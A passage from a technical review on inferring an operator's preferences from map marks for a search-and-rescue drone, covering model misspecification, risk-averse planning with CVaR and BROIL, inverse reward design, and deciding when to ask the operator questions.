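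The experiments used simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world responds to their actions, or were still learning the task. The researchers also fitted a model to ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved closer to their actual behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell without sudden jumps.

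Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems rarely have. They also point out that two reward functions with similar numbers can rank policies in opposite orders. The experiments avoided the first problem because each task had only one unknown number, such as the location of the landing pad. But in the valley where the trail follows the stream, shifting weight between the trail and the stream does not change the fit, so the constant c would be zero and the bound would guarantee nothing.

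The bound can also be very loose. Suppose a map has eight directions of flight and rewards of at most 1, and the software assumes a discount of 0.95 when the person's is 0.90. Hong and colleagues' formula for short-sightedness then guarantees only that the divergence is at most 160, which is too large to be useful. The experiments provide better evidence than the formula does that ordinary biases do limited harm in small problems.

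All of this work concerns the best estimate, not the width of the posterior around it. Suppose a mild bias shifts an estimate by 0.3. With the intervals in the table of trail marks, the true value would lie well inside after 6 marks, just inside after 100, and far outside after 1,000. When data are scarce, honestly stated uncertainty is wide enough to cover a small error in the model, though not one as large as a missing ridge.

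### Preferences that change

The standard likelihood gives every mark the same weight, regardless of when the operator placed it. Suppose an operator places six visit marks on trails, learns that a ground team has covered those trails, and then places six avoid marks on trails. The software estimates a trail weight of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.57, which doesn't match the operator's preference at any point in the search.

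One correction is to give older marks less weight. If each mark counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, the estimate becomes −1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0, which is in the right direction and suitably uncertain. But if what the operator wants is stable, the same rule would discard good evidence. RINAO starts afresh from the current inputs, so it doesn't have to choose whether to discount older marks, but this works only if the operator removes the marks that no longer apply.

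Preferences can also appear to change because of practice. An operator who is new to the tablet may mark better after an hour without wanting anything different. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people whose preferences stay fixed while their choices improve. Knowing only that someone will eventually choose well is generally not enough to recover all their preferences, because they may never show how they rank the poorer options. For a Boltzmann-rational learner, the paper gives an error bound that depends on how often the learner visits each situation.

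### Remedies

#### Inferring β and noticing that nothing fits

Bobu and colleagues treat a low β as a warning sign. They fix the overall size of the weights so that only β reflects how strong the preferences are, and they infer β and the weights together. If the person's actions can be explained only with a low β, whatever the weights, the robot's hypotheses probably leave something out.

For example, a robot that moves a cup to a table has features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of staying close to the table, the posterior put high probability on the right weights and the highest β. After a real person's shakier demonstration, it favored the right weights and a moderately high β. The third demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The posterior then spread almost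 evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

The robot can stop to ask, ignore the input and carry on with its task, or plan with the posterior. At β = 0, all weights predict the behaviour equally well, so the posterior over the weights equals the prior and the unexplained input has no effect.

In the ridge example, the even split of blue and red marks would also push β towards zero. That would be a useful warning, although an operator with no view about trails would produce the same result.

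The more serious weakness, which Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, is that a missing feature can look like ordinary noise. Suppose an operator places 20 visit marks on trails and three avoid marks on trail cells that lie under cliffs. With α at 0.9 and a prior variance of 10, the trail weight comes out at about 2.5, and the model predicts three or four avoid marks out of 23, so their number raises no suspicion. Their location should, because if slips were random, the chance that the three avoid marks would fall on exactly the three cells under cliffs is 1 in 1,771. Software without a feature for cliffs cannot make this calculation, but a rescuer who sees the surprising marks highlighted on the map might spot the pattern.

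#### Tempering the likelihood

Another remedy is to trust all the evidence less. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w)^η × P(w)

At η = 1 the tempered posterior is the usual posterior, and at η = 0 it is the prior. With η = 0.1, the 100 marks on trails count as ten, and the standard deviation rises from 0.20 to 0.62. The interval is wider but still centred on 0, so the true values of 3 and −3 are still almost five standard deviations away. Tempering works better against overcounting, as when an operator marks the same meadow ten times for a single reason. Choosing η requires held-out data, which a rescuer with six marks doesn't have.

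The starting belief that Merker and colleagues use is more selective, because it leaves out only the evidence about the neglected features. It depends on identifying those features correctly. In some simulations the software wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected and threw away good evidence, so it performed worse until the person's answers made up for the loss. In a study with 12 people, the selective version again did better, but the researchers had told the software which feature was neglected.

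#### Widening the hypothesis space

Neither remedy supplies the missing ridge. A designer can add the feature, or let the operator draw it. A more general safeguard is to add a second term to each cell's value:

value of a cell = weighted sum of its features + a local term

The local term can be a Gaussian process over map coordinates, which stays uncertain about cells far from any mark. As before, this makes marks on one trail count for less on the next. Bobu and colleagues add that richer models still leave things out and may overfit the latest input. Such models can also explain more of a person's behaviour by accident, which makes it harder to notice that something is missing. The thesis version of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that nobody will fully eliminate misspecification, except possibly in very narrow domains.

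#### Learning from people with known preferences

A designer can also replace the assumed model of the person with data. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the reward behind a person's behaviour from examples of behaviour paired with rewards. The behaviour can be clumsy, biased or even a gesture, as long as the training examples include similar behaviour. They prove that, under certain conditions, the inferred reward approaches the mean of the true posterior as the amount of training data grows. One condition is that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases the network is later used on.

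The experiments used simulated robots and simulated mistakes. Rescuers could supply real examples during training exercises, as they could for KD-BIRL, but they may mark a map differently when someone is actually missing. The method also returns a single reward function, so a planner that needs a variance would have to get it elsewhere.

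## Planning with a distribution over rewards

Once the software has a distribution over what the operator wants, it still has to choose a flight. For many planners, most of the distribution doesn't affect that choice.

### When the mean is enough

Let μ be the list of feature totals that a flight collects on average, such as its total closeness to trails and to streams. If the operator's weights are w, the flight's return, meaning its total reward, is μᵀw. Averaging over the posterior gives

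E[return] = E[μᵀw] = μᵀE[w]

= the return if the weights were exactly E[w]

The return is a sum of cell values, weighted by how often the drone visits each cell. A planner that maximises expected return therefore needs only the posterior mean of those values, not their variances or covariances. This is also true when the values come from a Gaussian process or a neural network. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that planning this way will "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

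The result assumes that the planner will learn nothing more about the operator's wishes before the flight ends, and that those wishes are independent of everything else uncertain about the flight. The second assumption fails if the operator marks a stream because the backpacker probably followed it, since the stream's value and the backpacker's location are then correlated.

The mean can differ from the MAP estimate, as it did in the first example of the trail and the stream. Computing the mean still requires some form of posterior, even if the planner then uses only the mean.

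Averaging also gives more influence to hypotheses with larger rewards. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the operator prefers trails to streams by 1, and a 40% chance that they prefer streams to trails by 2. Streams then score higher on average, with 0.8 against 0.6 for trails, which is correct if the 2 reflects a stronger preference. But a strong preference and careful piloting can produce the same hand-flown routes, so the 2 might come only from the prior. If the designer rescales both hypotheses to the same size, trails score higher.

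RINAO's predecessor, the search system that Ray and colleagues built, computes a Gaussian over the weights but passes only the mean map to its planner. The reward for each step of a flight is the sum of a time penalty, a reward for finding the missing person and the cell's mean value, which counts only on the first visit. The reward for finding the person has to exceed the highest value on the operator's map, or the drone may fly to high-value cells and ignore evidence about where the person is. In simulations with inputs from five professional rescuers, the system found 18% more victims than current operational methods. The planner maximises the average total reward and doesn't plan for further input, so using the variance map would not have increased that average.

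### Conditional value at risk

A planner that has to avoid bad outcomes needs more than the mean. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over the worst given share of cases. Here a case is one possible reward function. To find the 10% CVaR of a flight, the software computes the flight's return under each reward function in the posterior and averages the lowest tenth. The return at the edge of that tenth is the value at risk. For a Gaussian,

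10% CVaR = mean − 1.755 × standard deviation

After one visit mark on a trail, cell A (trail only) and cell B (trail and water) had the same mean value but different variances.

| Cell | Mean | Standard deviation | 10% value at risk | 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.63 | 2.05 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| B | 1.63 | 3.77 | −3.2 | −5.0 |

A planner that maximises expected value ranks the two cells equally, while one that maximises CVaR chooses A. These figures come from the Laplace approximation. The exact posterior for cell A has a thinner lower tail, and its 10% CVaR is about −1.4. An error in the tail that barely affects the mean can therefore make a large difference to a cautious planner.

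The cautious choice also depends on what the planner compares each option with. Adding the same unknown amount to every option never changes which has the highest mean, but it can change which has the highest CVaR. The difference between cells B and A is the water weight, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. If the software measures rewards relative to A, then A scores 0 and B has a CVaR of −5.5, so the cautious choice is A. Measuring relative to B reverses the scores and makes B the cautious choice.

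RINAO's marks provide a natural zero, the value at which an operator is equally likely to mark a cell blue or red. Comparisons between options don't provide a natural zero, so the designer has to choose a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if this choice is arbitrary, the planner may always select whichever option happens to have a value of zero, unless another option has a higher value under every reward function in the posterior.

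### Trading the average against the worst cases

Looking only at the worst tenth of cases ignores the other nine tenths. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise known as BROIL, which chooses the policy π that maximises

λ × E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[ψ(π, R)]

R is a reward function drawn from the posterior, and ψ measures how well the policy does under it, usually by its return. At λ = 1 the planner uses only the mean of ψ, and at λ = 0 it uses only the worst cases. The user chooses λ and what share of cases counts as the worst.

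In the first example, there is a 60% chance that the operator values only trails and a 40% chance that the operator values only streams. A flight spent entirely on trails returns 1 or 0, so its mean is 0.6 and its 10% CVaR is 0. A flight that divides its time equally returns 0.5 under either hypothesis. BROIL scores the trail flight at 0.6λ and the divided flight at 0.5, so it divides the flight whenever λ is below 0.83. A planner that uses only the mean would spend the whole flight on trails.

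BROIL also allows policies that choose actions at random, and ψ averages over those random choices. A drone that tosses a coin to decide whether to spend its only flight on trails or streams gets the same score as one that splits the flight between them. Averaging makes more sense for decisions that recur many times.

In one of the paper's two case studies, a factory with many machines can either replace a machine's parts or do nothing and risk damage that could become very expensive as the machine ages. Nobody has demonstrated what to do, so the planner works from a prior, represented by 2,000 sampled reward functions. With λ = 1, the planner maximizes expected return and never replaces anything, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. When it considers only the worst 1% of cases, it sometimes replaces parts at the second and third stages of ageing, and always at the fourth. Intermediate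 values of λ reduce expected return slightly but greatly improve the worst cases.

#### Computing the plan

The calculation is practical because of another formula for CVaR, which applies to any finite list of sampled reward functions:

CVaR = max over c of [c − (average shortfall below c) / (share of worst cases)]

The shortfall is how far a return falls below c, or zero if the return is above c. The planner solves for c and for how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each sampled return is linear in those frequencies, so the problem is a linear programme, which standard solvers handle quickly. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of situations in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Maximising the value at risk instead is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every such problem efficiently. The linear programme requires a discrete map and a known model of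 how actions work. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) removes both requirements by improving the policy in small steps.

#### Caution relative to a demonstration

The second case study has a grid of white and red cells whose costs are unknown. One demonstration keeps to white cells on its way to the exit. This suggests that red is worse than white, but it doesn't show how much worse. The robot also has to start from a part of the grid where it has seen no demonstration.

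At λ = 1, the robot takes a shortcut through red. At λ = 0, where only the worst 5% of 2,000 posterior samples count, it still crosses one red cell, because white cells may also carry a penalty and the longer route crosses many of them. The robot avoids red completely only when ψ is its return minus the demonstrator's. Because the demonstrator never entered a red cell, any reward function that heavily penalizes red then counts strongly against the shortcut. As λ rises, the robot starts taking the shortcut under this version too.

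Both versions of BROIL had better returns across the posterior than an earlier risk-neutral method and an earlier worst-case method. This confirms that the optimisation works, but the comparison had no true reward, so it could not show whether the posterior was right about what the person wanted.

#### Why not plan for the very worst case?

A planner could also ignore probabilities and prepare for the most damaging reward function possible. Brown and Niekum use a driving simulation to show how poorly this approach can work. Given a single demonstration of safe driving, they computed upper bounds on how much worse three policies might be than the best possible one. They compared a purely worst-case bound, which ignored how probable each reward function was, with a bound on the value at risk, computed from posterior samples.

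| Policy | Average collisions | Worst-case bound | Value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and keeps right | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, so a driver who always keeps right differs from the demonstration most in its use of lanes, and the worst-case reward function penalises that difference. Such a reward function is very improbable given the demonstration, so the posterior gives it little weight.

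### A stated reward as evidence

All these plans start from a posterior over what someone wants, but a robot's designer often just writes down a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating that function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. They call this problem inverse reward design.

Their likelihood assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

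P(stated weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(β wᵀφ̃)

Here φ̃ is the list of average feature totals a robot would collect in training if it followed the stated weights, and β is how reliable the designer is. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever weights the designer states. The likelihood then doesn't depend on the true lava weight, so the posterior for that weight equals its prior. A stated lava weight of zero is therefore no evidence that the designer is indifferent to lava.

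The same applies if the designer's list of features omitted lava, as long as the robot's hypotheses include a feature for it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward can come from a different set of functions than those the designer could write.

Normalising the likelihood requires solving a planning problem for every other possible stated reward, to find the behaviour it would have produced. One of the paper's two approximations avoids this. The robot solves the training environment with the stated reward, treats the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on them.

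#### Lavaland

The experiments use a grid called Lavaland. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the simulated designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer never mentioned but also wants the robot to avoid. The experiments measure the share of runs in which the robot enters lava.

A robot that plans with the mean lava weight will drive straight across lava if the prior on that weight is symmetric around zero, because the mean is then zero. This happens even if the robot knows the weight is uncertain. The researchers therefore drew a set of weights from the posterior and had the robot maximise its reward under the worst of them.

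A planner can pick the worst weights once for the whole route or separately at every step, which is stricter. If the operator values either trails or streams but not both, a route with one cell of each is worth 1 under either hypothesis. The step-by-step method counts 0 for each cell, as if the operator might value neither. In trials of both methods, the stricter one kept the robot out of lava more reliably. When samples are limited, it needs only one that penalizes lava heavily, while the whole-route method needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every kind of terrain at once. The best reference point in these trials was the average feature totals from training, so the robot fell back on behaviour that resembled what the designer had seen.

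When lava had its own feature, the robot avoided it, while a robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through it. The inference also helped when two sensors' readings had matched in training but differed on lava, which one sensor read as the target and the other as grass. The robot went instead to the real target, where the readings matched.

In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell instead of a feature that identified lava. The designer's reward came from a linear fit to examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The robot still avoided lava, because reward functions that implicitly penalised lava were as probable as the one the designer had stated. When a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target and the planner then couldn't treat it as unfamiliar.

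No human designer took part in these tests. The researchers also chose their planning method by comparing several on two of the tasks, so the results probably overstate its performance somewhat.

### Mean and CVaR policies on the same maps

Bajgar and colleagues compared the two kinds of planning on the 100 small maps they had used to test QVIRL's coverage. For each way of computing the posterior, they derived one policy that maximises the mean return and another that maximises the 10% CVaR. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The last two columns give each policy's scores on the reference posterior from ValueWalk, where scores can exceed 100.

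| Posterior and policy | True return | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

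With the reference posterior, caution made almost no difference to the average true return. The gap of 0.4 is far smaller than the standard errors of 1.8 and 1.3. Those errors also imply that the true return varied less from map to map under the CVaR policy, as caution is supposed to ensure, with a standard deviation of about 13 instead of 18.

With QVIRL's own posterior, the CVaR policy lowered true return by 3.9 points and return averaged over the reference posterior by 16.8 points, and it raised return in the worst tenth of cases by only 0.7. Bajgar and colleagues attribute the policy's weak worst-case results to the tails of QVIRL's posterior, which are less accurate than its mean, even though its 90% intervals have good coverage.

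The pattern was different for AVRIL, whose posterior was so poor that the mean policy did worse than moving at random. Caution raised the true return by 59 points, so it can limit the damage from a bad posterior, but both AVRIL policies remained far behind the others.

In the last row, the policy that the simulated expert would have liked best looks too risky for any cautious planner, given the available evidence. Its CVaR is −4.1 because it crosses cells that the demonstrations never covered, and the posterior gives some probability to those cells being bad.

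### Uncertain wishes and uncertain ground

Much of the evidence for cautious planning mixes uncertainty about what a person wants with uncertainty about the world. Suppose the operator values a picture of the ground in cell X at 10, but trees have an even chance of blocking the camera. In cell Y the view is clear, but the operator is equally likely to value the picture at 10 or at 0. Both cells are worth 5 on average.

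BROIL averages over what might happen on the flight before selecting the worst reward functions, so cell X has a CVaR of 5 and cell Y has a CVaR of 0. A planner that takes the worst tenth of all outcomes, whatever their cause, gives both cells 0. A better map of the tree canopy would help with X, while more information from the operator would help with Y.

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) learned a distribution of rewards from recorded comparisons between robot movements. Movements that people had rarely compared got a wider distribution. The robot then maximised conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst part of the distribution. A second version differed only in maximising the mean. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, the CVaR version's average reward was 7% worse than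 the second version's, but its average over the worst ten of 100 test runs was 16% better. It spent 22 steps per run in a region the researchers had designated as risky, compared with 53 for the second version. For a simulated swimmer, the CVaR version's average was 13% worse overall and 14% better over the worst tenth of runs.

However, the risky regions also had random disturbances that pushed the robot off course. A cautious robot would benefit from avoiding these regions even if it knew exactly what people wanted, so the results do not isolate the effect of uncertainty about preferences.

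#### TravSUITE

A test on a full-size off-road vehicle has a similar limitation. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about four hours of expert driving to fill in parts of the map that the sensors cannot see and predict a distribution of costs for each cell. The planner takes the CVaR of each cell separately. Together, map completion and risk estimation reduced navigation errors by 80% and increased speed by 5%, but these figures come from a 1.4-kilometre course in snow, apparently with one run for each version.

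| Version | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, no map completion | 4 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Learned costs with map completion | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
| The same, with CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 |
| Hand-designed cost formula with map completion | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |

Interventions fell from four to one, a 75% reduction. The 80% figure seems to come from adding collisions to interventions, which counts some events twice. Two of the three avoided interventions came with map completion, although that version also had a larger network. Adding CVaR removed one more intervention and both collisions, and reduced the average speed by 6%. The 5% speed increase over the version without map completion matches the top speeds, while the average speed rose by about 4%.

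The hand-designed formula was faster than the cautious version and needed no more interventions, but its one intervention was a collision. The counts are so small that a single patch of snow could change the ranking.

CVaR helped most clearly when the vehicle met traffic cones on the trail. The training data contained no cones, and the network's average cost for them was low enough that a vehicle planning with the average drove at them. The cost distribution for those cells was wide, so the CVaR was high and the cautious version steered round the cones through the grass. The uncertainty was about what the objects were and how costly it would be to cross them, since the driver clearly didn't want to hit cones. The distribution describes each patch of ground, not the possible preferences of one user. Triest and colleagues also describe their uncertainty estimate as rudimentary. The test supports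 caution on unfamiliar terrain but provides almost no evidence about caution when the driver's wishes are unclear.

### The price of caution

A robot that avoids whatever it is uncertain about will avoid good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would treat a giant pot of gold the same way as lava if the designer had mentioned neither. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

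For a rescuer, this could mean that the drone neglects large parts of the map. With RINAO's prior, each feature that no mark has tested can add as much as 10 to a cell's variance. A trail cell has a 10% CVaR of −2.0 after one visit mark, −5.0 if it also has water, and −7.0 if it has both water and a building. A missing backpacker could easily be near water or a building. The operator hasn't objected to either, and may just not have marked them yet.

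The drone might also choose a bare ridge over the trail. The linear model gives a ridge far from every mapped feature a value near zero, with almost no uncertainty, even though the software has the least information about such places. The ridge therefore has a CVaR of −0.1, and a planner that maximises CVaR alone would rank it above a trail cell of the kind that the operator marked "visit". The trail would rank higher only after about five such marks. With BROIL's objective, one mark is enough if λ is above 0.54. Adding a local term to each cell's value would remove the ridge's false appearance of safety.

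A designer can also adjust caution during the drive, as TravSUITE does. Its planner becomes a little more cautious whenever the vehicle is going fast and a little less whenever it is barely moving. On the test course, the planner was at its most cautious setting most of the time. It became less cautious in a few stretches of dense vegetation, where treating every uncertain bush as an obstacle would have stopped the vehicle. A search drone could similarly accept more risk of going against the operator's wishes as its battery runs down and it runs out of places that a cautious planner would search, though progress in a search is harder to measure than speed.

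The prior could provide some of the caution that CVaR provides. Suppose a designer believes that one in ten unfamiliar kinds of terrain is disastrous, with a value of −100, and that the rest are harmless. The mean value of unfamiliar terrain is then −10, and even a planner that uses only the mean will take a fairly long detour to avoid it. If unfamiliar terrain is sometimes very valuable, the prior can include that too.

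This approach requires the designer to assign numbers to disasters, which they may be unable to do, and a mean that depends on rare extreme values is very sensitive to errors in their probabilities. CVaR instead requires the designer to judge how much average performance to give up. The marks on the map do not determine λ, and a value that is sensible for vacuuming an office would be dangerous in traffic. In a search, it is even unclear which choice is cautious, since flying over a place the operator would rather skip wastes some battery, while skipping a place the operator wanted searched could lead to a death.

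Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that risk-averse planning works only some of the time, and they expect the robot will have to ask the designer follow-up questions. By asking about the lava, the robot could also find out about the gold.

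## Deciding when to ask the user and what to ask

A rescuer may have a radio in one hand and little attention to spare, so a question from the drone is a distraction. Before asking, the software should estimate how much the answer would improve the flight.

### The value of an answer

The value of information is how much better the system expects to do if it learns something before acting:

value of information = (average, over the possible answers, of the best expected reward given that answer) − (best expected reward now)

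Suppose the drone has enough battery for one more cell and must choose between cell A (trail only) and cell B (trail and water). After one visit mark on a trail, both have a mean value of 1.63, so choosing now earns that much on average. They differ only by the water weight, with its mean of 0 and variance of 10. If the operator could state that weight exactly, the drone would fly to B when it is positive and to A when it is negative. On average this adds

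0.40 × √10 = 1.26

where 0.40 is 1/√(2π). The software should therefore ask about water if the interruption costs less than 1.26 units of reward.

A perfect answer about the trail weight would be worth nothing here, because both cells have the trail. The value of the water question also depends on how close the choice is. If the water weight had a mean of −5 and the same variance, the answer would be worth only 0.08, because it would rarely change the choice.

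Operators sometimes answer wrongly, which makes their answers less valuable. If the operator picks between the two cells according to the Bradley–Terry model, the answer is worth 1.10. The loss is small because most wrong picks happen when the two cells are nearly equal in value. If the operator also taps the wrong cell by accident one time in ten, however much the cells differ in value, the answer is worth only 0.88.

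A system with only a point estimate would value all these questions at zero. Its water weight is exactly 0, so it assigns no probability to an answer that would change its choice. A designer could program it to ask whenever two options are nearly tied, but it would then also interrupt operators who had already made clear they didn't care which cell came first.

The calculation needs a value for the operator's time in units of reward, and the marks on the map don't provide one. It also has to include every decision the answer will affect. If the drone faces five choices like the one between A and B, the same perfect answer is worth 6.3.

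Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, apply this reasoning to a robot that packs objects into bins alongside a person. The robot can act on its own, ask for a preference, ask the person to teach it a skill, or leave the task to the person. To decide whether to ask for a preference, it plans all the remaining tasks under each possible answer and averages the costs of those plans. It asks if that average plus the cost of asking is no more than the cost of its current plan. In simulation, the total cost of the interaction was 12% to 20% lower than with the best competing method, and on a physical robot it was 23% lower. Those figures reflect all the robot's decisions, including when to learn a skill, so they don't show how much asking about preferences helped on its own.

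Looking only one question ahead can miss useful pairs of questions. Suppose one cell is worth 1.5 for certain, and another has water and a building, each equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. Even if the operator likes water, the second cell is worth only 1 on average, so an answer about water alone can't change the choice, and the same is true for buildings. But there is a one-in-four chance that the operator likes both, in which case the second cell is worth 2. Asking both questions therefore raises the expected value of the choice by 0.125.

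### Three ways to choose a question

Many systems choose the question that will teach them most about the reward function, whether or not the answer affects a decision. The usual measure is expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over the weights of H(answer | weights)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term measures how unsure the system is about what the person will answer, and the second measures how unsure a person with known weights would be. The best questions are easy for the person to answer, but the system can't predict the answers.

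An alternative is to reduce expected regret, where regret is the value of the best plan for the person's true preferences minus the value of the system's plan. If the drone commits to cell A, its regret is zero when the water weight is negative and equals the weight when the weight is positive, so its expected regret is 1.26. A perfect answer would remove all the regret, so the value of that answer is also 1.26.

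A more cautious system can use the 95% worst-case regret, the level that regret exceeds only 5% of the time. For cell A it is 1.645 × √10, or 5.2.

These measures can favour different questions. Suppose the software has already planned a flight, the operator has time for one question, and any answer will be correct:

- There are four lakes beyond the drone's range, and the operator is equally likely to care most about any of them. The drone could ask which one.
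- The plan skips a stream. There is an even chance that this loses 3 units of reward.
- The plan crosses a campsite. There is a 10% chance that the operator objects and that this loses 8 units.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected regret removed | 95% worst-case regret removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which lake? | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the stream? | 1.00 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Avoid the campsite? | 0.47 | 0.8 | 8 |

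The question about the lakes is the most informative, but no answer to it would change the flight. Minimising expected regret means asking about the stream, and minimising worst-case regret means asking about the campsite. However, the worst-case measure can change abruptly with the chance of an objection. If that chance were 4% instead of 10%, the 95% worst-case regret would be zero and the drone would never ask about the campsite.

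Information gain has an advantage when nobody knows what decisions will come later. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) proves that choosing the most informative question each time works nearly as well as planning the whole sequence. For example, 30 questions chosen this way give at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence of 10. The proof relies on diminishing returns: each answer adds less information the more the system already has. The value of information doesn't always have diminishing returns, as the pair of questions about water and buildings shows.

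#### Asking where the plan could be worst

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use worst-case regret to decide where a robot should ask for a demonstration. Their method, ActiveVaR, takes these steps:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior, and plan with the MAP estimate.
2. For each place where the robot might start, compute how much worse that plan is than the best plan under each sampled reward function.
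3. Find the 95% worst-case regret at each place, and ask the person what to do at the place where it is highest.
4. Update the posterior with the answer, and repeat until the highest value falls below a threshold.

The threshold can be a percentage of the best possible return. At 5%, the robot stops asking once its plan very probably earns within 5% of that return, according to its posterior. This is easier to interpret than a threshold on entropy, but it depends on the posterior being accurate.

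In the paper's illustration, a grid has cells of four colours with unknown values. With an earlier method, the robot asks the user about the place where the best action is most uncertain, and its second question is about a place next to a blue cell. The answer is of little use, because a robot starting anywhere in that part of the grid has to cross blue. With ActiveVaR, the robot asks about a place next to a yellow cell instead.

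ActiveVaR selects the place with the largest possible loss, which may not be the place where an answer would reduce the loss most. In the valley where the trail follows the stream, a demonstration can't separate the two weights, even if getting them wrong would cause a large loss. A full calculation would predict the effect of each possible answer, as Vats and colleagues do, but would take more computation.

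### What choosing questions gains

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that generates pairs of driving manoeuvres and asks people which they prefer. It chooses each pair to eliminate as much as possible of the space of candidate reward weights, a rule known as volume removal. In simulated driving, it learned the reward faster than systems that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new manoeuvres to ask about.

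The benefit of choosing questions carefully depends heavily on how rare informative questions are. Brown and colleagues tested ActiveVaR on 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, asking for critiques of whole routes. It did only slightly better than asking about routes from random places, because so many features varied from cell to cell that almost every route was informative. In a sparser environment, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst actual loss below 0.01. A map with one stream among thousands of empty cells is closer to the sparse case, so a rescuer would probably gain more from well-chosen questions than the first test suggests.

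In the same test with critiques, a method based on information gain learned more per question than ActiveVaR. But it took 866 seconds (about 14 minutes) to choose each question, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds. In that time, an operator can answer many of ActiveVaR's slightly less informative questions.

*Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) studies a robot that collects scientific images and can send its operator only a few questions. In simulated environments, a rule for choosing questions based on the regret of the robot's path earned up to 17% more reward per mission than the next-best rule. This supports choosing questions by their effect on the route when communication is scarce.

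Poor uncertainty estimates also lead to poor questions. Bajgar and colleagues compared three methods on small maps, using information gain to choose the starting points for up to 30 five-step demonstrations. QVIRL, the variational method whose intervals had good coverage, learned almost as well as sampling. AVRIL, whose intervals were far too narrow, stopped improving after about ten demonstrations. In a spacecraft-landing simulation, QVIRL began with one demonstration and selected later starting points from 100 candidates. Both information gain and ActiveVaR clearly beat random selection there, which supports choosing questions deliberately but doesn't show which rule is better.

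### Questions that people can answer

A question can be highly informative by the software's calculations but impossible for the user to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose only information is that its speed should be between 0 and 10 metres per second. To rule out half the possibilities, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Nobody can tell these speeds apart, so the answer is close to random.

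Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal, a method for choosing questions, gives its highest score to a question with two identical options, because each answer then has a probability of one half whatever the person wants. The method worked in earlier experiments because the optimiser usually stopped at other high-scoring questions before finding one with identical options, which would be useless. Information gain measures how much more uncertain the system is about the answer than the person is. It gives identical options a score of zero because the system and the person are equally uncertain.

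In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 answered questions from a real robot arm. Each set of 30 questions contained 15 chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier than the volume-removal questions in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the information-gain questions. Compared with random questions, however, information-gain questions produced only slightly fewer wrong answers in simulations.

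People can also say that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues include this answer in the likelihood, with a parameter for the smallest difference a person notices. When that parameter is 1, a person gives this answer 46% of the time if the options are equally good and 10% of the time if one is better by 3. The answer therefore favours equality over a difference of 3 by 4.6 to 1, whereas a hesitant choice in the earlier confidence model slightly favoured a large difference.

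They also subtract a penalty for interrupting the user from each question's information gain, and stop asking when no question scores above zero. The designer then has to state that penalty in bits. A penalty in units of reward is easier to judge, because an operator can compare ten seconds of attention with ten seconds of flight.

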